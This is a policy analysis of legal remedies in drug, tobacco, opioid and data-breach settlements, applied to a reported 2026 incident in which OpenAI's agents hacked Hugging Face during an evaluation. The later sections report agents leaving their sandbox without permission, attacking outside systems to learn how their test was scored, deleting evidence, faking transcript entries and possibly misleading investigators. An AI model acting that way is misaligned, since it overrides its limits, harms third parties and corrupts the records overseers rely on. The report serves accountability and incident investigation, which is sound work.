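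The most important discovery from the register concerned Avandia, GlaxoSmithKline's diabetes drug, rather than Paxil. The company began by posting the results of 65 Avandia trials, according to KFF Health News' *GlaxoSmithKline To Begin Posting Clinical Trial Results Online Today* (September 2004). In 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski combined 42 trials, most of which had never appeared in a journal, and found that patients on Avandia had 43% higher odds of a heart attack.

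Avandia's sales, once about $3 billion a year, had fallen by more than half by 2009. In 2010 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) severely restricted the drug, and European regulators suspended it. The FDA lifted most of its restrictions in 2013, after a re-examination of a large trial did not confirm the extra risk. So the register let outsiders raise a serious concern, but it did not prove them right. GlaxoSmithKline had given the FDA a similar analysis in 2006, so regulators might have acted without Nissen and Wolski, but patients and doctors would probably have found out later.

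The register's summaries were not always enough to assess a trial. In 2015, Le Noury and colleagues published a reanalysis of Study 329, the best-known trial of Paxil in adolescents. The original paper had described the drug as effective and generally well tolerated. The new team had access to about 77,000 pages of patients' case records and concluded that Paxil worked no better than a placebo and caused more harm, including suicidal behaviour. GlaxoSmithKline provided those records under a later data-sharing policy, not under the 2004 settlement.

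Other companies began to disclose more for reasons that had little to do with GlaxoSmithKline's settlement. In September 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials that researchers had registered in advance. Between May and October 2005, as the journals' deadline passed, the number of trials on the US government's register rose by 73%. In 2007 Congress required companies to report the results of many trials. The settlement itself therefore only made one company's results available a few years early, though these happened to include the results for Avandia.

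### The tobacco and opioid archives

The tobacco companies had to release far more documents. Minnesota sued them in 1994, and the May 1998 settlement opened roughly 35 million pages of their internal documents to the public in two depositories. A national settlement that November made the companies put documents on websites as well. Researchers did not get easy access until 2002, eight years after Minnesota sued, when the University of California, San Francisco opened a free library where anyone could search the documents.

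Access was worse where a company controlled the depository. At British American Tobacco's depository in Guildford, England, visitors had to request files in person and wait for copies. In 2004 Muggli and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that the company had monitored what visitors were looking at.

Researchers have used the archives in more than a thousand publications. In 2000, for example, Ong and Glantz showed how Philip Morris had tried to undermine a large European study of second-hand smoke and lung cancer. The study cost its organisers up to $3 million over ten years, while Philip Morris planned to spend $2 million in one year on its response. In 2006 a federal judge relied heavily on internal documents when she ruled that the companies had conspired to deceive the public about smoking.

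Some tobacco company documents would have become public even without the lawsuits and settlements. In 1994 an anonymous source sent Stanton Glantz, a professor at UCSF, about 4,000 pages from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson. Those pages were enough for several damning articles and a book, but came mainly from one company. Researchers would still have had little chance of seeing how the whole industry coordinated its response.

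UCSF and Johns Hopkins University opened a similar archive for the opioid industry in 2021, about seven years after governments began filing the current wave of lawsuits. It now holds millions of documents, many of which came from settlements and bankruptcies. The drug maker Mallinckrodt supplied about 1.4 million of them. Endo, another manufacturer, agreed to hand over its documents and pay $2.75 million towards archiving them. In a 2022 article, Yakubi, Gac and Apollonio used documents from Oklahoma's opioid lawsuit to show how companies had targeted veterans and older adults in their marketing, including through organisations that appeared to be independent.

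A settlement can also keep evidence from the public. When Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, settled with Kentucky for $24 million in 2015, the state agreed to destroy its copies of about 17 million pages of evidence. The health news site STAT went to court to obtain the few documents left in the court's files, and got them in 2019.

Companies may also destroy the evidence before anyone asks for it. The consulting firm McKinsey advised Purdue on selling more OxyContin, and a senior partner later pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice for destroying records of that work. An archive can't include what a company has already deleted, so a duty to preserve records has to start well before a settlement.

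### Does earmarked money stay where it should?

In November 1998, tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, which the states could spend on anything. The US Government Accountability Office found that between 2000 and 2005 the states put about 30% of what they received into health care, 23% into closing budget gaps and 3.5% into tobacco control. In recent years states have spent under 3% of their tobacco revenue (settlement payments plus tobacco taxes) on prevention, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group.

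The settlement did reduce smoking in other ways. Cigarette companies raised their prices to cover the payments, and some smokers cut down or quit. The settlement also paid for an independent foundation to run anti-smoking advertisements. Farrelly and colleagues (2005) compared places where young people saw more or fewer of these advertisements, and estimated that the campaign accounted for about 22% of the fall in youth smoking between 1999 and 2002. The foundation received a relatively small sum and had a single purpose, and it may have done more to prevent smoking than most of the money that went to the states.

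The lawyers who negotiated the opioid settlements tried to ensure that most of the money would go towards addressing the harm from opioids. Under the *Teva Global Opioid Settlement Agreement*, at least 85% of the main payments must fund "opioid remediation", which includes treatment, prevention and overdose medicine. State laws and agreements that divide the money with cities and counties must reserve at least 70% for future remediation. The agreement describes other uses as "disfavored" but allows them within these limits if the government reports them.

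The 85% rule applies to the whole period of payments, not to any single year. Teva's payments run until July 2035, according to *TEVA Payment Flow* (2025), a chart from the National Association of Attorneys General. A state could therefore fall short of 85% for several years and still say it will make up the difference later.

The money is reaching the governments. By September 1, 2026, the administrator had paid out $923 million of the $948 million it had allocated from Teva, according to BrownGreer's figures. It is harder to find out what happened to the money after that.

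KFF Health News, a health policy news service, tracks how governments spend opioid settlement money, together with researchers at Johns Hopkins and the nonprofit Shatterproof. Governments received more than $6 billion from the settlements in 2022 and 2023. They spent or committed about a third and set aside another third. Nobody could trace the rest because many places published no reports, according to Partnership to End Addiction's *New Database Catalogs More than 7,000 Ways Opioid Settlement Cash*.

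The trackers found nearly $2.7 billion of spending and commitments for 2024, according to KFF Health News' *How Governments Spent Opioid Settlement Money*. This total doesn't show whether governments improved, because the trackers changed their method, and KFF Health News' *Opioid Settlement 2024 Expenditures Methodology* (2025) warns against comparing the 2024 database with the earlier one. Disclosure is incomplete. Only seven of the twelve states that had promised to publish all of their spending had done so by late 2024, according to *Opioid Litigation Proceeds* (2025), a fact sheet from LAPPA, a group that studies drug laws.

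Slow spending can be a sign of careful planning. Warren, Michigan, still had $2.7 million of settlement money unspent in December 2025. An adviser to the state's counties said that many local governments had taken time to plan programmes they could sustain.

A bigger weakness is that governments can use settlement money to replace their own spending. Teva's agreement lists approved uses with words such as "expand" and "provide", but according to a footnote, these words give no preference to new programmes over existing ones. A state can therefore pay for an existing treatment programme with Teva's money and spend what it saves on roads. A tracker would record this as spending on treatment, even though the state did no more to treat addiction than before.

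That temptation grows as other funding shrinks. Governing's longer account of the 2024 data describes cuts to federal grants and expected cuts to Medicaid, the public insurance programme that pays for more addiction treatment than any other payer. In 2025, over the attorney general's objections, New Jersey's legislature gave $45 million of opioid settlement money to hospital systems worried about such cuts.

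The opioid rules still look much better than having no rules. KFF Health News describes arguments over what counts as a good way to fight addiction, whereas after the tobacco settlement many states didn't even claim to be spending the money on reducing smoking. But the earmark guarantees only that governments label the money as spending on addiction. To show that they were doing more, their spending would have to be compared with what they spent before the opioid settlement.

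### Purdue's successor

Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected the company's first plan, which would have protected its owners, the Sackler family, from lawsuits by people who had not agreed to give up their claims. A bankruptcy court confirmed a new plan on November 18, 2025, and it took effect on May 1, 2026, according to Purdue Pharma's *Notice of Plan Effectiveness* (2026).

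The new settlement is worth about $7.4 billion. The Sacklers will contribute up to $6.5 to $7 billion, including $1.5 billion paid on the first day, according to *Purdue Pharma completes chapter 11 restructuring* by Davis Polk, the law firm that represented Purdue. Most of the money goes to governments to reduce harm from opioids. People who became addicted or lost relatives will share up to $865 million, less than 12% of the total.

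More than 99% of the creditors who voted supported Purdue Pharma's bankruptcy plan. Those who refuse to release the Sacklers from their claims get a smaller payment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Purdue Pharma Gets Court Nod for Bankruptcy Exit, Sackler Deal*. Some opponents had appeals pending in May, according to ElevenFlo's *Purdue Pharma*.

Purdue no longer exists as a business. Its operations passed to Knoa Pharma, a new public-benefit company owned by a nonprofit foundation. Knoa will sell medicines for overdoses and addiction at or below what they cost to make, according to Purdue Pharma (2026). Any excess revenue goes to state and local governments and the foundation to address the opioid crisis, according to the New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James Secures Approval of Purdue Bankruptcy Plan* (2025).

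Knoa is a more ambitious remedy than a fixed supply of naloxone because it can keep providing medicines after the Sacklers finish paying. It also avoids the main problem with Electrify America, since the wrongdoers don't own the business. But Knoa still sells opioid painkillers, and the more it sells, the more money there is to treat addiction. In 2020, 25 attorneys general objected to an earlier version of the plan, partly because it would have tied governments to the OxyContin business. A foundation separates governments from the business somewhat, but after seven months it is too early to tell how Knoa will behave.

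The plan also requires the publication of more than 30 million documents about Purdue and the Sacklers' opioid business. Purdue first pleaded guilty in 2007 to misleading doctors and patients about OxyContin. If that case had made such documents public, researchers and regulators might have learned much more about how companies promoted opioids, and learned it while the epidemic was still growing.

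### Do integrity agreements prevent repeat offences?

The 2007 case did include an attempt to change Purdue's behaviour. Purdue signed a corporate integrity agreement with the health department's inspector general, who polices fraud against Medicare and Medicaid. Such agreements usually last five years and require a company to train its staff, appoint a compliance officer and pay an outside firm to review its conduct. In return, the inspector general lets the company keep selling to the federal health programmes.

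The agreement did not stop Purdue from breaking the law. In 2020 the company pleaded guilty to further federal crimes, including a conspiracy to mislead the Drug Enforcement Administration that ran from 2007 to 2017. The conspiracy spanned all five years when Purdue was supposed to be under supervision.

Pfizer also signed integrity agreements in 2002, 2004 and 2009, each after a settlement over its own or a subsidiary's conduct. The 2009 case cost Pfizer $2.3 billion and involved illegal marketing that had continued after it signed the 2004 agreement.

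The problem extends well beyond these two companies. Arnold, Stewart and Beck found in a 2020 *JAMA* article that 22 of 26 large drug companies paid penalties for illegal activities between 2003 and 2016, totalling about $33 billion. These figures show that reoffending is common, but they don't show that the agreements are useless, because the companies that sign them have already got into trouble and would probably reoffend more than others anyway. There appears to be no good study comparing similar companies with and without an agreement.

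Part of the explanation may be that the main threat isn't credible. The inspector general can bar a company from Medicare and Medicaid, but barring Pfizer would have cut millions of patients off from its medicines. In the 2009 case, a subsidiary was convicted instead of Pfizer, which kept selling to both programmes.

More specific terms may work better while they are in force. In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline pleaded guilty and paid $3 billion over its conduct with several drugs, which included failing to give the FDA some safety data on Avandia. Its integrity agreement barred it from paying American sales staff according to how much they sold in their territories. The company had begun to end that practice in 2011, before the agreement, but the agreement may have helped that change last. The agreement expired in 2017, and two years later GlaxoSmithKline brought back sales targets for some staff.

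## What have cybersecurity settlements and orders achieved?

Companies that lose people's data are often put under the same kind of supervision as Purdue and Pfizer. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, usually orders such a company to run a security programme and let outsiders review it for many years. Customers sue separately and tend to settle for a mix of cash, free services and promises of better security. These cases resemble the Hugging Face attack more than the oil spill and opioid cases do, but their headline figures are just as unreliable. In the largest case, the lawyers valued a free service at more than 70 times what the company would pay for it.

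### How does an FTC order work?

The FTC enforces a law against unfair or deceptive business practices. It normally cannot fine a company for a first violation, but it can order the company to change and then seek penalties if the company breaks the order. In 2025 the maximum penalty was $53,088 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation can count as a separate violation.

Most companies agree to an FTC order instead of fighting it. The agreed order resembles a consent decree, except that the FTC issues it and goes to court only to enforce it. Under the standard terms, the company must run a written security programme that suits its size and the sensitivity of its data. An outside assessor, whom the company hires and pays, reviews the programme every two years, and the order traditionally lasts 20 years. In 2025 the web hosting company GoDaddy came under such an order after intruders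 got into its customers' sites and data. The FTC also barred it from misrepresenting its security.

LabMD, a small medical testing laboratory, contested the FTC's case against it. An employee had installed file-sharing software on a work computer, which exposed a file of information about roughly 9,300 patients. In 2016 the FTC ordered LabMD to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme, although the laboratory had stopped operating by then. A federal appeals court overturned the order two years later.

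In *LabMD v Fed Trade Commission*, Tjoflat (2018) assumed that LabMD's carelessness had been unlawful but found the FTC's order unenforceable. The order told LabMD to rebuild its whole data security programme to "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness" (quoted in Mondaq's *Eleventh Circuit Concludes FTC Data Security Order Unenforceable*), without telling it to stop any particular practice. Tjoflat imagined the FTC trying to enforce the order. The FTC's expert testifies that a reasonable programme needs some extra safeguard, LabMD's expert disagrees, and the judge can find nothing in the order to settle the matter. If the judge sides with the FTC, LabMD faces punishment for lacking a safeguard that the order never specified.

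An order to keep file-sharing software off LabMD's computers would have been clear, but it would have done little to stop the next intruder, who would probably have got in some other way. Similarly, an order telling OpenAI to test its models "safely" would be too vague, while one telling it only to fix the vulnerability its agents used in July would be too narrow.

In seven orders from 2019, the FTC combined a general duty to run a security programme with specific safeguards, such as access controls, encryption and staff training (FTC, 2020). The orders also required assessors to identify the evidence behind their conclusions, and a senior executive to certify every year that the company was complying.

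The agency has also shortened some orders. Inside Privacy's *FTC Announces 10-Year Information Security Consent Orders* describes two 10-year orders, against Illuminate Education, which keeps school records, and Illusory Systems, which ran a service for moving cryptocurrency between blockchains. A hacker had accessed the data of 10.1 million students at Illuminate. National Law Review's *When We Take Security Seriously Isn't Enough* reports the FTC's allegation that a vendor had warned Illuminate about weaknesses almost two years earlier. The final order against Illuminate came in June 2026. It requires the company to delete data it doesn't need, according to *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (Mealey's, 2026), which reduces the amount of data another breach could expose.

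The Illusory order is more relevant to AI. Hackers took about $186 million from the company's service in 2022. The order requires Illusory to return any stolen assets it has recovered to their owners. It also requires the company to have a way to "quickly pause or limit" a system that can take irreversible actions, such as sending money that nobody can get back, if the system behaves unexpectedly. An order could require the same control from a developer that tests agents capable of attacking computers, and an assessor could check that it works by using it.

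Some lawyers want the FTC to abandon the 20-year term. Bloomberg Law's *The FTC's 20-Year Consent Order Policy Is Burdensome and Unfair* (2026) proposes five to ten years. Even a ten-year order against a frontier developer would need some way to update its list of safeguards.

### Equifax: a service or $125?

Equifax, one of the three big American credit reporting agencies, announced in September 2017 that criminals had stolen personal information about some 147 million people. In July 2019 it settled with consumers and regulators. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Order Granting Final Approval of Settlement* (2020) sets out the terms. Equifax would pay $380.5 million into a fund, plus up to $125 million more if needed to cover people's documented losses, and spend at least $1 billion on data security and related technology over five years.

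Most of the 147 million people had no losses they could document. The settlement offered them credit monitoring, which alerts people to changes in their credit reports, such as a loan someone else took out in their name. Experian, an Equifax competitor, would provide it for four years, and Equifax for up to six more. People who already had monitoring could ask for up to $125 in cash instead.

The pool for this cash option was $31 million. Fortune's *Equifax data breach settlement funds* (2019) calculated that it could pay $125 to at most 248,000 people, or about one in 600 of those affected. Within days of the announcement, applications had far exceeded expectations, so the FTC's *Equifax data breach pick free credit monitoring* (2019) urged people to take the monitoring instead. Many people later reported getting $5.21, according to NBC4. If everyone got that amount, about 6 million people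 shared the pool.

| | Credit monitoring from Experian | Cash instead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the settlement advertised | Four years of service, worth about $1,200 at retail | Up to $125 |
| Who could choose it | Anyone affected | People who already had monitoring |
| Successful or pending claims | More than 3.3 million by December 2019 | About 6 million, judging by the payments |
| Share of those affected | 2% | 4% |
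| Amount per person | About $16 (cost to Equifax of each extra subscriber) | $5.21 in the first round |
| When it began | February 2022 | December 2022 |

More people chose the cash than the monitoring, but that doesn't reliably show which was worth more. Many applied while they still expected to get $125. People who chose the cash were also supposed to have monitoring already, so a second subscription would have done little for them.

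The consumers' lawyers, Canfield, Keller, Siegel and colleagues (2019), told the court in *Plaintiffs' Motion to Direct Notice of Proposed Settlement to the Class* that monitoring for all 147 million people would cost more than $282 billion at retail prices. They also disclosed that Equifax would pay about $16.40 per person if more than 7 million people signed up for Experian's service. In the notation used earlier, *c* was about 0.014.

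The court nevertheless used retail prices, valuing the 3.3 million claims for monitoring at roughly $6 billion, about $4 billion of it for Experian's service. At $16.40 each, the Experian subscriptions would have cost $54 million. The court also added the $6 billion to the value of the fund, although the fund was paying for Experian's service.

Monitoring could still have been a good remedy, since Equifax could buy it cheaply in bulk. But $54 million is the figure to compare with the cost of other remedies.

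The monitoring also came late because appeals held up the settlement. People could not activate it until more than four years after Equifax announced the breach, according to Equifax Data Breach Settlement's *Frequently Asked Questions*, although Equifax had offered everyone a free year of its own monitoring in 2017. The monitoring may also have guarded against the wrong danger. Equifax's *Settlement Claims Administrator Sending Final Payments* attributes the theft to members of the Chinese military, who were probably more interested in espionage than in identity fraud.

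The ordinary damages worked best. Tens of thousands of people who documented their losses received full compensation, and the fund still had enough money for the administrator to lift the cap on the cash option and send second payments. Cash claims of all kinds totaled about $70 million, by Equifax's account, and the lawyers received $77.5 million.

### Is a company's own security spending a remedy?

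The largest item in the Equifax settlement was a requirement that the company spend $1 billion on its own data security. Before it settled, Equifax had already announced plans to spend $1.25 billion on technology and security between 2018 and 2020. The settlement made the $1 billion mandatory and gave a court the power to check that Equifax spent it, but it probably did not increase the company's budget by that amount.

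Equifax offered a similar settlement to the banks, which had their own claims because they had to deal with any fraud that followed the breach. Under the *Financial Institution Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2020), the banks would share up to $5.5 million in cash, and Equifax would spend at least $25 million on security measures relevant to them.

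T-Mobile's settlements show the problem more clearly. In 2021 a hacker stole information about 76.6 million current, former and prospective customers of the phone company. T-Mobile settled in July 2022, and Hunton's *T-Mobile to Pay $500 Million to Settle Claims Related to 2021 Breach* and many others reported the total as $500 million. Only $350 million of this went into a fund for payments to customers, legal fees and administration. The other $150 million was T-Mobile's own spending on data security and related technology in 2022 and 2023.

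That spending had to exceed T-Mobile's "budgeted baseline", a sensible condition but one that is hard to check because the company writes its own budget. T-Mobile (2022) told investors that its earlier financial forecasts already allowed for the extra $150 million. Outsiders can't tell whether the company had anticipated the settlement or had planned to spend the money anyway.

The lawyers asked for 22.5% of the $350 million fund. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri's *Order and Judgment Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2023) also expressed this fee as 15.75% of the larger figure of $500 million, which helped the lawyers by making their share look smaller. An appeals court overturned the fee in 2024.

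T-Mobile suffered more breaches in 2022 and 2023, when it was supposed to be spending the $150 million. In September 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, settled its investigations of the 2021, 2022 and 2023 breaches. T-Mobile paid a $15.75 million penalty and promised to spend another $15.75 million on its own cybersecurity over two years. It also agreed to many specific improvements, such as dividing its network into sections so that an intruder in one cannot easily reach the others.

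The FCC called these investments "long overdue" in *In the Matter of T-Mobile US, Inc* (2024) and estimated that they would probably cost about ten times as much as the penalty. If that is right, T-Mobile would spend many times the promised $15.75 million on the listed improvements alone. The separate promise to spend that amount doubled the headline figure but probably had no other effect.

The decree is lenient in other ways. The FCC will not penalise T-Mobile for breaking it if no customers come to harm and the company has a reasonable plan to fix the problem. T-Mobile must obtain a forensic report after any incident affecting at least 10,000 customers and give it to the FCC on request, but it can claim that parts of it are legally privileged.

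Better security is worth requiring, and in some cases it may do customers more good than a few dollars each, but it shouldn't count towards the price of a settlement. EPA's policy on environmental projects excludes work that the law already requires. Under that rule, a company could not get credit for protecting data it already had a duty to protect. The spending also does not help people whose information is already for sale. Many of them are former customers, who gain only if T-Mobile still holds their data.

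### Microsoft's free logs

Microsoft provided a more useful remedy without a court order. In July 2023 it revealed that a hacking group based in China had obtained one of its private encryption keys and used it to read email at two dozen or more organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. A federal agency had noticed the intrusion in its security logs, which record who opens which messages. Microsoft charged extra for the log that showed the intrusion, so customers on cheaper plans could have had the same intruders in their email without any way to notice.

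After heavy criticism, Microsoft promised to give customers these logs for free. The Record's *CISA, Microsoft expands access to logging tools after data breach* reported that the offer included detailed records of email access and more than 30 other types of log. Microsoft's *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* announced that all government and commercial customers would be eligible, starting that September. Federal agencies did not get the logs until about seven months after the breach, according to SC Media's *Microsoft finally expands free logging to all federal clients*.

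The breach may only have hastened Microsoft's decision to stop charging for the logs. The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, had already identified several logs as critical for detecting attacks, and its director said the agency had been working with Microsoft for over a year. It is also debatable whether a company deserves credit for no longer charging for a safety feature. The logs are also useful only to organisations that have someone to read them.

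Still, this is one of the best in-kind remedies in any of the fields covered so far. Microsoft gave up some sales and took on some storage costs so that organisations these hackers had never attacked could detect similar attacks by anyone. A cash settlement with the two dozen victims would not have helped those other organisations. The remedy's weakness is that no court order holds Microsoft to its promise, whereas one held GlaxoSmithKline to its trial register.

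### Deleting models

The FTC has also ordered companies to destroy AI models that they built with wrongly obtained data. It has done so in at least three well-known cases:

- Everalbum ran a photo storage app. The FTC accused it in 2021 of misleading users about facial recognition and of keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and any facial recognition models it had developed with users' pictures.
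- WW, formerly Weight Watchers, collected data from children as young as eight through a diet app without their parents' permission. In 2022 it agreed to pay $1.5 million and to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it.
- Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and its system produced thousands of false matches. In 2023 it accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance. It also had to delete the images it had collected and the models it had built from them.

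Lawyers often call this kind of deletion "algorithmic disgorgement", though the company loses an asset it should not have had rather than handing over its profits. That removes some of the reason to take data unlawfully, which a small fine would not do. But deletion does not compensate the people whose data the company took or whom its software harmed. According to the FTC, Rite Aid's staff searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false facial recognition match. Destroying the software later gave her no compensation.

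Deletion can also come too late to matter. Everalbum's successor, Paravision, said it had released a new model that did not use the users' photos several months before the FTC announced the case. A frontier developer might likewise replace a tainted model long before a court orders it destroyed.

Deleting a model that is still in use could be an enormous penalty. Bloomberg Law argues that deletion orders could hurt the United States in its competition over AI. That is a weak reason to let a company keep what it made from stolen data, but the penalty should still be proportionate. A court would probably hesitate to destroy a model that cost billions of dollars if only a tiny fraction of its training data came from Hugging Face's servers. It could instead order OpenAI to keep that material out of future training. Either order would need an exception for forensic records, because the agents'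 traces may well contain data they copied from Hugging Face, and deleting the traces would destroy the evidence that Delangue wanted published.

### Do the orders prevent further violations?

The outside assessments have a poor reputation. The lawyer Megan Gray examined them in 2018 and found them much weaker than audits, because an assessor could rely on what the company's managers asserted.

Facebook came under a 20-year FTC privacy order in 2012. The accounting firm PwC assessed Facebook's privacy controls and concluded that they were working effectively over the two years to February 2017. During those two years, Facebook learned that an app developer had passed data about tens of millions of users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order.

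Orders have not always prevented further privacy and security failures. Twitter agreed to one in 2011, after hackers had taken administrative control of its service. While the order was in force, between 2013 and 2019, Twitter asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, then let advertisers use this information to target them. It paid $150 million over this in 2022, about 3% of its revenue for the previous year. In 2020, with the order still in force, a teenager and his accomplices tricked Twitter's staff and took over accounts including those of Barack Obama and Elon Musk. The FTC also said that Rite Aid had violated a data security order from 2010.

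These are famous failures, and the orders' average effect is as uncertain as that of the drug companies' integrity agreements, because neither has a good comparison. The FTC's changes since 2019 may also have helped. Facebook accepted a tougher order with a more independent assessor, and in 2023 the FTC accused Facebook's parent company, Meta, of new violations, partly because that assessor had found gaps in the company's privacy programme. That is a better result than PwC's clean report, but it also suggests that a $5 billion penalty had not been enough to make the company comply.

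The orders' clearest achievement is to make a second offence expensive. Without the 2012 order, the FTC could not have made Facebook pay $5 billion. The first victims get nothing from this, but a developer that expects to run many more risky tests would have a strong reason to avoid a second offence.

### What if the company is the attacker?

Nearly all of these cases involve a company that somebody else broke into. Hugging Face was in that position in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked it. If the FTC applied the GoDaddy order unchanged to that attack, Hugging Face would have to hire the required assessor, and OpenAI would have no obligations.

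A closer precedent is SpyFone, which sold apps for secretly monitoring other people's phones. In 2021 the FTC banned the company and its chief executive, Scott Zuckerman, from the surveillance business. It also made them delete the illegally collected data and notify the phones' owners. The FTC has since refused Zuckerman's request to cancel the order. A similar ban on testing agents would be hard to justify, because SpyFone intended its customers to spy on people, whereas nobody has shown that OpenAI intended the attack. The duty to notify fits much better. OpenAI could tell every account holder whose credentials its agents used exactly what the agents did.

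An order to improve security would also affect OpenAI differently than T-Mobile. T-Mobile has some reason to secure its network without an order, because doing so protects the company as well as its customers. A better sandbox would mostly benefit outsiders, so OpenAI has less reason to pay for one and a court has more reason to require it. But the sandbox would protect outsiders only from OpenAI's agents, so Hugging Face would still have to defend itself against everyone else's agents.

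## Should developers have to release forensic records?

OpenAI could tell those account holders what its agents did because it has most of the agents' execution traces. Hugging Face started with only its own logs, which recorded what an intruder did on its machines. Those logs could not show what the agents were trying to achieve, what they told one another or where they put everything they copied.

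Delangue asked OpenAI to publish all the traces. The case is strong for giving victims the records of what happened to them and for letting independent investigators see nearly everything. Publishing every trace is harder to justify because some contain stolen credentials and working attacks.

### What did OpenAI publish?

OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21 and published a 37-page technical report on August 26, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In that report, OpenAI described the intrusion in more detail than Hugging Face's first disclosure had. The agents ran code on 41 of the machines that serve Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

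OpenAI also admitted that its staff had seen warning signs. Around May 26, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it.

These were candid admissions, but OpenAI still chose what to include. For example, it identified one of the affected services only as "Organization 1".

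The public accounts also disagree on some basic facts. OpenAI's report dates its first contact with Hugging Face to July 17, a day later than Willison's timeline. According to California's complaint, OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. But according to both the technical report and Willison's timeline, OpenAI had already detected agents attacking its own systems. The original logs and messages could probably resolve both disagreements.

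### What could outside investigators see?

On the same day as OpenAI's report, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published their own 91-page analysis. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt had agreed with OpenAI on July 29 to answer seven questions, including one OpenAI had added. They planned to spend two days at its offices but went back twice because the data had gaps. OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts (their word for execution traces) for the first two visits, then ran a broader search that brought the total to about 1,300. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and they spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

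This access let them study the agents' motives, which nobody could have learned from Hugging Face's logs. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was scored, not to steal the answers. They often recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined it anyway.

The agreement left out several questions that victims and regulators care about, so the researchers did not assess how much the agents had compromised, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or how the behaviour arose in training. They also could not run the model that did most of the hacking. OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from accessing the model too.

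OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It removed some details of how the main model was trained and used, saying they were intellectual property. It also limited the researchers to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Their private report to OpenAI had more than 100, so they paraphrased some of the others. They judged that OpenAI had removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions. Readers have to trust the researchers on this, which is better than having to trust OpenAI.

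The traces are not fully reliable. Some agents looked for ways to alter their own transcripts, and more than 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had faked, though all the fakes the researchers found were small and obvious. Other activity was missing, and the researchers estimated that they had a little over 90% of what the agents did on the message board. A victim's own logs are therefore a useful check on the developer's records.

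Few victims could read such records unaided. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), so the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse them. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them. The work used about $400,000 of API credits, which OpenAI provided for free.

### What did outsiders find on their own?

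On September 25, eight people published a dataset assembled entirely from public information. Three of them work at the startup Parse and had learned two weeks earlier that OpenAI's agents had tried to use its product in June. While looking into that, they discovered that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack had left pieces of their work in public web links. The team reassembled more than 80,000 payloads, the chunks of code and data the agents had sent.

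Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* reports that the agents searched Hugging Face's internal Slack messages, ignored clear signs that the data was sensitive and tried to delete evidence. It says that nobody had publicly disclosed any of these details before. This is slightly overstated, because OpenAI had already reported that its agents got into Hugging Face's messaging platform. More importantly, anyone can now check such statements against part of the evidence.

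The team removed credentials, personal information and details of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Hugging Face asked it to remove usernames, repository names and some further infrastructure notes. The team also chose to withhold the names of the link services and any material it had not decoded.

Hugging Face said it already had copies of these payloads and had revoked the exposed access keys in July. But it had not known about this list of links, which had stayed public for more than two months. Any attacker who came across the links could have read them, but defenders who relied on the official reports did not know to look for them. OpenAI held the traces of the agents that made the links, so it was probably in the best position to find them and warn Hugging Face.

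### What did California get?

Governments have asked for records too. In August, 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California opened a formal investigation that month and served a subpoena on September 29 (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

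By the time California sued on November 16, it had received little that it considered useful. The Attorney General's Office complained that it had been given "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages that OpenAI had sent to outsiders. It also accused OpenAI of refusing to give details of every incident the company knew about.

That is one side's account, and seven weeks is a short time for a large company to collect and review evidence. OpenAI had also told the state how often it had lost control of its agents, which is a difficult admission for a company to make. In its defence, OpenAI cites the two reports described above.

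OpenAI has published much more about the Hugging Face attack than companies usually publish about their security failures. But that attack was already public, and regulators can learn little about the other incidents from those disclosures. A legal duty to hand over records would matter most for incidents that nobody outside the company has noticed.

### Who needs the records?

Victims need the records most urgently. European privacy law generally gives a company 72 hours to notify regulators after it learns of a breach of personal data, and the company must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. A hacked company normally cannot ask the intruder what it took, but Hugging Face could once it knew that the intruder was OpenAI.

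Other organisations may know even less. OpenAI has warned dozens of them that its agents entered their systems, and in some cases the agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses, as Stanciuc reported from California's complaint. A list of the files the agents opened would help these organisations much more than a general warning. The late discovery of an attack on the code repository RubyGems suggests that some victims may not realise anything happened until somebody tells them.

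Researchers, by contrast, want the records to learn why agents behave this way. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with the power to run the models and study their training data. An agent's written reasoning in the traces may suggest why it joined an attack, but researchers can test that explanation only by changing something, such as the instructions or the training, and seeing whether the agent still joins.

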